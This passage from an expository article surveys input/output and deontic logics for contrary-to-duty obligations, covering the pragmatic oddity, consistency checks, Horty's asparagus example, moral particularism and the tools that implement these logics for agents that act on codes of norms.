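Backtesting changes the definition of the output instead. An obligation x holds in situation A if O3 yields x for some A′ ⊆ Cn(A) that is consistent with x. This is meant to ensure that x was obligatory before the violation. In the meeting example, m and m ∧ ¬s pass with an empty A′, and s passes with A′ = {¬m}. The oddity m ∧ s fails because the duty to send the note depends on ¬m, which is inconsistent with m.

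The last suggestion is to replace classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Parent and van der Torre illustrate it with a system by Kosta Došen. Step 2 of the fire derivation then fails. But the pragmatic oddity remains, because the dog is part of the input and triggers the norm about the sign without a contradiction.

### Logics with a consistency check

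Parent and van der Torre went on to develop the consistency condition. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *The pragmatic oddity in a norm-based semantics*, argue that primary and secondary obligations are of different kinds and should therefore not be joined. They present two logics, which differ in how they represent conflicts between norms. In 2018, Parent and van der Torre, in *I/O Logics with a Consistency Check*, added a logic that can also chain obligations. Each of the three logics has SI, EQ and one of these rules:

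- R-AND: from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x ∧ y), if a ∧ x ∧ y is consistent.
- R-AND′: from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x ∧ y), if a ∧ x and a ∧ y are each consistent.
- R-ACT: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, x ∧ y), if a ∧ x ∧ y is consistent.

If one norm requires p and another ¬p, R-AND leaves the two duties separate, while R-AND′ also yields p ∧ ¬p.

For the man who stays away, the logics with R-AND and R-AND′ yield only m and s. SI turns (⊤, m) into (¬m, m), so the duty to attend doesn't drown, but neither rule can join m to s because ¬m ∧ m is inconsistent. The logic with R-ACT yields m, s and m ∧ ¬s. It derives m ∧ ¬s from the input ⊤, where everything is consistent, and SI then carries it over to the input ¬m. Of the three, only this logic gives guidance to the man if he changes his mind. All three prevent the pragmatic oddity without causing drowning, which Jan Broersen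 and van der Torre had listed as an open problem in 2012.

The semantics for R-AND shows how. An obligation x is in the output if there is a finite, non-empty set M of norms such that:

- the body of every norm in M follows from the input,
- x is equivalent to the conjunction of the heads of M, and
- x is consistent with those bodies taken together.

Constrained output rejects m because it is inconsistent with the whole input, ¬m. The new definition checks m only against the body of its own norm, ⊤.

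For R-ACT, one chooses a set M of norms and a set B of consequences of the input. B must contain the body of at least one norm in M, and the bodies of the others must become available as one detaches obligations. Again x must be equivalent to the conjunction of the heads of M and consistent with B. Parent and van der Torre prove that the rules derive exactly these obligations, whereas constrained output has no such proof system. The key step in the proof is that every obligation derivable from M follows from the heads of M, and so from x. Since x is consistent with B, the steps needed to derive x all pass the consistency check.

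A side effect of the check is that the norm (d, ¬d), "if there is a dog, there ought to be no dog", yields nothing, because its head contradicts its body. The unconditional norm (⊤, ¬d) does yield ¬d when there is a dog, so anyone writing a code of norms has to use that form.

A more serious difficulty is that R-ACT still allows irrelevant obligations, by a detour. With the fire norm added to the meeting code:

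1. SI turns (⊤, m) into (¬m ∨ f, m).
2. SI turns (f, e) into ((¬m ∨ f) ∧ m, e), because (¬m ∨ f) ∧ m implies f.
3. (¬m ∨ f) ∧ m ∧ e is consistent, so R-ACT gives (¬m ∨ f, m ∧ e).
4. Since ¬m implies ¬m ∨ f, SI gives (¬m, m ∧ e).

The absent man again has a duty to attend and leave the building. Backtesting does not help either, since m ∧ e passes with A′ = {¬m ∨ f}. In 2014 Parent and van der Torre expected a consistency condition on ACT to solve both problems, but it stops only the direct derivation. The indirect derivation depends on inferring f from ¬m ∨ f and m. A paraconsistent logic that allows the step from ¬m to ¬m ∨ f must give up this inference, or m and ¬m together would imply f. Combining the consistency check with a paraconsistent base logic would therefore block both derivations. R-AND avoids the problem without changing the base logic, but only because it doesn't chain obligations.

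### Reasoning by cases and permission

Olszewski and colleagues extend the R-AND logic with their generalised rule for reasoning by cases, which joins both the bodies and the heads of two norms with "or". To prove completeness, they show that any derivation can be rearranged so that this rule is applied first. They then need only add every norm the rule yields to the code and apply the semantics for R-AND. In the meeting example, this gives three obligations besides m and s, none of them useful to the man. These are m ∨ s, m ∨ ¬s and a tautology that comes from combining (m, ¬s) with (¬m, s).

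They then work out how the consistency check affects negative and positive permission, which they call weak and strong. Because only one explicit permission can be used to derive a strong permission, permission to drink and permission to drive do not together imply permission to drink and drive.

The pragmatic oddity has a counterpart here. Suppose a person ought to keep a promise but, if they break it, may explain why. With the unrestricted rule AND, it follows that someone who breaks the promise is permitted to keep it and explain why they did not, a conclusion that R-AND blocks.

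Olszewski and colleagues obtain rules for strong permission by taking each rule for obligation and turning one premise and the conclusion into permissions. They prove these rules complete for seven logics: out1, out2, out3, O1, O3 and the logics with R-AND and R-ACT. Because the rules never combine two permissions, the proof requires that one can rewrite every derivation to use each norm only once.

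This fails for their own logic of cases. Suppose (a, x) is a permission and (b, y) and (c, z) are obligations. One can combine (a, x) with each obligation separately and then join the results to derive (a ∨ (b ∧ c), x ∨ (y ∧ z)). To use (a, x) only once, one would have to join y and z first, which the check forbids if b ∧ c ∧ y ∧ z is inconsistent. They have no completeness theorem for weak permission, because it would have to characterise what the rules cannot derive.

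### Tracking dependence on a violation

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo took up the proposal to join only independent obligations and built it into defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based system in which stronger rules can defeat weaker ones. In their view, the oddity is a joint duty that no one can comply with, not the fact that the dog owner has both duties. In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity* (2019), they therefore allow a joint obligation of x and y to be derived only after each has been derived separately, and only if ¬x does not occur in the proof before the obligation of y, nor ¬y before the obligation of x. In the meeting example, one can derive the obligations of m and s but not of m ∧ s, because the proof of the obligation of s has to use ¬m.

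This method also detects indirect dependence. Suppose that anyone who breaks a promise counts as a defaulter and that defaulters ought to apologise. Proving the duty to apologise requires first proving that the person broke the promise and is therefore a defaulter, so the method blocks the joint duty to keep the promise and apologise. R-AND does not detect this dependence because it compares the duties only with the bodies ⊤ and "this person is a defaulter", and neither logically excludes keeping the promise.

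But the result could depend on the order of the proof. If a second norm requires y regardless of the violation, one proof allows the joint duty while another blocks it. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022), in *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, replaced the method with one that builds conclusions from the facts. They showed that the time needed to decide whether a joint obligation holds grows only polynomially with the size of the code. Their method uses a simpler language, in which the heads of norms consist of atomic statements and their negations, possibly arranged as a duty followed by its substitutes in case of violation. This language cannot express a single norm requiring guests to sing and dance, which O1 treats as a package.

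### Weakening SI instead

*Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic* (Li, Yu and van der Torre, 2025) returns to the original operations, keeps WO and replaces SI. Under the new rule, an obligation x carries over from a to a ∧ b only if the code does not forbid a ∧ b given a. The man's duty to attend therefore still holds when it rains, but not when he stays away.

They first tried a condition familiar from preference-based logic, which checks only whether b is forbidden given a. It fails because one can again get around it through an intermediate step. In an example by James Forrester, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. With k for killing and g for gentleness, one can move from ⊤ to k ∨ g and from there to k, and neither step adds anything forbidden. The duty not to kill then carries over to the situation where Smith kills, and contradicts the duty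 to kill gently. The revised condition applies to the new situation as a whole and blocks the last step.

The rule depends on what cannot be derived, so one cannot simply apply it until nothing new appears. Li and colleagues borrow a method from logic programming. They guess a complete set of obligations, use it to decide which applications of the rule are allowed, and accept the guess if the rules then generate exactly that set. They prove that exactly one set passes this test for their counterpart of out1.

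For the man who stays away, a version with chaining yields Cn(s), the same answer as constrained output, so the duty to attend is lost. The gain appears if the code forbids notes unconditionally, replacing (m, ¬s) with (⊤, ¬s). Constrained output can then keep either (⊤, ¬s) or (¬m, s), so the sceptical option yields no duty and the credulous option yields both s and ¬s. The logics with R-AND and R-ACT also yield both, as separate obligations. Li and colleagues obtain only s, because the duty not to send a note does not carry over to a forbidden situation.

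Their logic does worse when a norm states an exception to another rather than a response to its violation. It can then make every formula obligatory, which constrained output avoids. For their counterparts of out2, out3 and out4, they have only sufficient conditions for such a set to exist. The meeting code meets the condition for out3, but a code as small as {(⊤, x), (a ∧ x, a)} does not.

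## What does this offer an agent that must act on a code of norms?

Constrained output, O3 and the logics with a consistency check give different results when the man in the meeting example stays away. An agent can follow only one of these logics, so someone has to choose which one it uses.

Parent and van der Torre wrote their 2017 paper on detachment to help with this choice. They leave open whether one method can serve every field, since legal applications involve permissions and conflicting norms, while linguists need an account of "ought" that fits into a larger theory of language. They compare methods by running them on benchmark examples such as Chisholm's, checking which inference patterns they allow, and testing them for abstract properties that make sense for any operation that derives obligations from norms and facts.

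Benchmark examples alone settle little, because people can reasonably interpret them differently. In Prakken and Sergot's cottage regulations, there ought to be no fence, but if there is one, it ought to be white. An owner with a brown fence can either remove it or paint it white. In Forrester's example, which has the same form, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Smith cannot undo a killing, so only the duty to kill gently can still guide him.

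### Properties that matter to an agent

Parent and van der Torre list ten properties, six of which they consider necessary for any deontic logic and four optional. Factual detachment, one of the six, requires that if the code contains (a, x), then the input a yields x. This requirement applies only when the input is exactly a, not when it is a ∧ b. Sceptical constrained output still violates it, because if the code contains both (a, x) and (a, ¬x), the input a yields neither x nor ¬x.

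The logics with a consistency check also fail this test, because they ignore norms whose head contradicts their body. "If the light is on, turn it off" looks like such a norm when written as (on, ¬on). Parent and van der Torre recommend using separate letters for successive moments, as in (on1, ¬on2). Whoever writes a code for an agent therefore has to decide whether each norm marks the present situation as a violation or requires a change in the next one.

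Violation detection requires that if x is obligatory in a situation, it remains obligatory when one adds the fact ¬x. For example, a driver who is speeding still ought to obey the speed limit. Without this property, an agent cannot record its own or others' violations. But the agent must not infer general duties from violations. If metro passengers must buy a ticket, then travelling without buying one is a violation. A rule that inferred general duties from violations would then imply that anyone who travels by metro *or buys a ticket* must buy a ticket.

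The 2017 paper uses the division of the output into violations and cues for action as a test. Every obligation that the facts do not already violate must come from some part of the code whose whole output is consistent with the facts. This prevents an old violation from generating new instructions. Suppose the only norm is (⊤, ¬k), meaning that Smith ought not to kill Jones, and Smith kills him. SI and WO together give (k, ¬k ∨ g) for any g. Since Smith can no longer make ¬k true, he can satisfy ¬k ∨ g only by doing g. If g stands for robbing Jones's house, Smith now has a cue to rob it. Parent and van der Torre prove that an operation fails the test if it allows WO and keeps every obligation when facts are added. This is another argument against WO, and unlike van Fraassen's, it does not need a conflict between norms.

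Norm induction, which is optional, requires that if the code yields x for the input a, adding (a, x) to the code does not change the output for any input. An agent whose logic has this property can store its conclusions as shortcuts. Without it, storing a conclusion can remove a duty, as the meeting code shows under constrained output with out3. For the input ⊤, the output contains m and ¬s. Suppose the agent saves ¬s as the norm (⊤, ¬s) and then learns that the man is staying away. The code now has two largest usable parts, one yielding s and the other ¬s. The sceptical option yields neither, so the agent no longer has a duty to send the note.

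Two of Parent and van der Torre's 2014 logics have all ten properties, but the two researchers expect norm induction to be the first property that later work relaxes. Under norm induction, every conclusion counts as a norm in its own right, which may suit some branches of case law but is probably too strong for norms in general.

### Rules with exceptions

Another optional property is factual monotony, which means that additional facts never remove an obligation. A code whose rules have exceptions needs a logic without this property. Parent and van der Torre advise building such a logic on top of a monotonic one.

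The philosopher John Horty has long doubted that preference-based logic can handle exceptions. His example comes from table manners:

- Do not eat with your fingers: (⊤, ¬f).
- Put your napkin on your lap: (⊤, n).
- If the dish is asparagus, eat with your fingers: (a, f).

When asparagus is served, the ban on eating with fingers should no longer apply, but the duty to put a napkin on one's lap still should. Obligations should therefore carry over to more specific situations unless something in the code overrides them.

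The usual preference-based definition also implies, more strangely, that the dish ought not to be asparagus. According to the code, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, but everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus, so the best worlds overall contain no asparagus. Horty objects that being served cold asparagus should not force anyone to consider less than ideal worlds.

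Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this "the fallacy of the prohibited exception" and answers it with two separate rankings of worlds. One ranks them by how good they are. A world w is at least as good as v if every norm violated in w is also violated in v, but a norm does not count as violated where another norm overrides it. One norm overrides another if:

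- it is impossible to fulfil both heads,
- its body is strictly more specific, and
- its body is consistent with the other norm's head.

The last condition distinguishes exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. "Kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because it applies only when someone has already broken that norm. "Eat asparagus with your fingers", however, is an exception to the general ban on eating with fingers. A dinner where people eat asparagus with their fingers is therefore as good as one where there is no asparagus and no one eats with their fingers, so the prohibition of asparagus disappears.

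Unfortunately the ban on fingers disappears with it, since there are now perfectly good worlds where people eat with their fingers. James Delgrande's 2020 account, from which Parent takes this ranking, has the same problem. To solve it, Parent also ranks worlds by normality. The code now includes statements such as "normally, the dish is not asparagus". An obligation "if a, then x" holds if there is a most normal world with a and x such that no most normal world with a and ¬x is at least as good. The unconditional ban on fingers is therefore tested only on dinners without asparagus, where eating with one's fingers violates the norm. The input a restricts the comparison to dinners with asparagus, and both f and n are obligatory.

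Normality needs its own ranking method because an exception remains unusual even when everything goes as expected. A penguin that does not fly is a normal penguin but still an unusual bird, whereas a guest who eats asparagus with their fingers, a permitted exception to the norm, has done nothing wrong. Parent therefore ranks worlds by which expectations they defeat, giving priority to more specific expectations.

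The drawback is that someone has to supply the statements about what is normal. Parent's theorem that overridden obligations do not drown assumes that the code includes, for every exception, a statement that its condition is abnormal. In a restaurant where asparagus is the normal dish, that assumption fails and the general ban does not hold.

### From preferences to constrained output

Parent also proves that a fragment of this logic corresponds exactly to constrained output. The fragment has no statements about normality and uses the traditional preference-based definition of obligation.

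The translation adds to the body of each norm the negation of the body of every norm that overrides it. The ban on fingers, (⊤, ¬f), becomes (¬a, ¬f), "if no asparagus, no fingers". By the theorem, x is obligatory given a in the fragment if and only if the rewritten code yields x for the input a under sceptical constrained output. The underlying operation is out4 with the input included in the output, which reduces to classical logic. Parent gives the full proof in the extended version of the paper (2026). The central step is to show that the best worlds where a holds are exactly those that satisfy one of the largest sets of norms consistent with a.

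Apart from the input itself and further logical consequences, the results for the dinner are:

| Input | Code as written | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| a | n | n and f |
| ⊤ | n, ¬f and ¬a | n, and f exactly if a |

With the original code and the input a, the ban on fingers conflicts with the norm about asparagus. The code has two largest consistent parts, which agree only about the napkin. After the rewriting, the ban does not apply to asparagus, so the conflict is gone and the guest ought to use their fingers.

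With the input ⊤, the original code yields ¬a, which prohibits the exception. The rewritten code avoids this but no longer yields ¬f, so a guest who does not yet know what is for dinner has no duty to avoid eating with their fingers. The normality statements prevent this drowning, but the fragment does not have them. The theorem therefore does not yet link constrained output to the part of the logic that Parent uses to answer Horty.

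Another result should worry an agent's designer. If the input is f, the rewritten code yields a, meaning that anyone eating with their fingers ought to be eating asparagus. This is reasonable as a remark about manners, but an agent that acts on every obligation would order asparagus because it was eating with its fingers.

Parent proves only one direction for the definition he uses in the full logic, again without normality statements. If the input is possible, whatever is in the constrained output is obligatory, but the converse fails when norms conflict. If a code requires both p and ¬p, this definition makes each obligatory, while sceptical output yields neither.

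The exact correspondence also gives an upper bound on the complexity of deciding whether an obligation follows in the fragment. The problem is in the class Π₂ᵖ, which contains problems where one must check every candidate and each check may itself require a search. Here the candidates are parts of the code, and the search is for a larger part that is still consistent. The bound relies on a 2017 result about input/output logic by Xin Sun and Livio Robaldo.

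In the abstract of *Input/Output Logic via Neighborhood Semantics* (2025), on PhilPeople, Brandon Hopkins opposes the prevailing view that input/output logics are separate from possible-worlds semantics. Neighbourhood semantics assigns a collection of propositions to each world instead of ranking the worlds. Parent's theorem gives Hopkins some support, but it concerns a version of input/output logic that includes the input in the output, which Makinson had set out to avoid. Parent's models also do not make the code redundant, because he computes both rankings from explicit lists. An agent needs such a list anyway if it must cite the norm behind a duty or stop following a repealed norm.

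### Principles or particular cases?

All this assumes that a code exists. Moral particularists, above all the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral thought depends on principles. Dancy argues from holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one case may not be a reason in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

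Horty replied that a system of principles with exceptions and priorities produces this pattern, so holism does not imply particularism. In *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, Parent (2011) strengthens the reply by showing that violations also change what counts as a reason. In Chisholm's original example, a man's duty to go and help his neighbours is a reason to tell them he is coming, unless he is not going.

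Parent adds priorities to constrained output to cover both sources of holism. From the largest consistent parts of the code, he keeps those with the most informative outputs, then those that the priorities favour, and finally removes norms that make no difference to the output. The remaining norms show what counts as a reason for what. This method also handles Horty's dinner if the norm about asparagus has priority over the ban on fingers. With out3, the input ⊤ yields ¬f and n, and the input a yields f and n. The older logic therefore gets a result that the translated fragment does not, and it needs no statements about normality, but someone has to provide the priorities.

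Parent's account differs from Horty's when more than two norms conflict. Suppose the protocol requires chemotherapy based on a patient's data, a weaker norm based on the same data forbids it, and the strongest norm requires anyone giving chemotherapy to use a drug to keep the patient's white blood cell count safe. If the count cannot be kept safe, Parent's method yields a duty not to give chemotherapy, because giving it would violate the strongest norm. Parent notes that doctors do postpone treatment in such cases. Horty's method sets aside the norm about blood cells, which nobody can fulfil, and still requires chemotherapy.

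Priorities work differently for beliefs than for duties. Students are normally adults, and adults normally have jobs. If we learn that a student has no job, we should still conclude that the student is an adult, even if the generalisation about jobs is stronger. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same treatment of priorities will work for both an agent's beliefs and its duties.

Parent has since connected this work to the proposal that machines should acquire norms bottom-up, by learning from cases. His argument weakens one motive for the proposal, since sensitivity to context is no reason to do without principles. But it does not show that learning from cases would fail, and a machine might learn principles and priorities that way. Joris Graff has proposed a framework that combines fixed rules with learning. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* (2026) says that the weight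 of each moral rule varies with the situation, and that a system can learn the weights from human input. People still write the norms under this approach, but they don't have to settle the priorities in advance.

### What a program can compute

Parent, Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues translated input/output logic into higher-order logic in 2019 and implemented the translation in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Steen has implemented his reduction to SAT in a prototype called rio. In *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi (Extended Abstract)*, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas present proof systems designed for automatic search, which cover the four original operations and the variants that Alexander Bochman developed for reasoning about causes. They also show that deciding whether a pair follows from a code is exactly as hard as deciding whether a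 formula is a tautology. That result is for output without constraints, which does not require searching for the largest consistent parts of the code.

None of these three projects covers O1, O2 or O3, or the logics with a consistency check. For a finite code, however, the definition of O3 leads to a test that needs only an ordinary SAT solver. To find out whether x is in O3(N, A):

1. Keep only the norms whose heads follow from x.
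2. Detach the heads of those norms whose bodies follow from A, add these heads to A, and repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Accept x if step 2 has detached at least one head and the detached heads together imply x.

O1 requires step 2 only once. The number of queries to the solver grows at most with the square of the number of norms. Listing the whole output can take much more work, because ten independent norms that apply at the same time already yield 1,023 different obligations under O1.

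So far, Parent's two rankings exist only as definitions and theorems. Programs are available for the monotonic part of the logic of obligation, but Parent lists mechanising the full system in Isabelle/HOL as an open problem.

All these methods take the facts as given, so an agent must establish for itself that the dish is asparagus or that the count is unsafe. Some of the facts it needs depend on rules, such as the rules for when an offer and an acceptance count as a contract. The 2017 paper leaves out such rules. In 2011 Parent suggested treating them as reasons for belief, but the chemotherapy example implies that their priorities would then have to be handled differently from those of the norms. Farjami's *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning* uses an implementation of input/output logic to reason about norms under uncertainty.

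An agent may also receive obligations that it cannot fulfil together, as when O1 yields both p and ¬p, and nothing in the output favours either. Parent's main planned extension of his 2026 logic is a procedure for resolving such conflicts by the relative strength of the obligations. The people who write the code would still have to decide how strong each obligation is.
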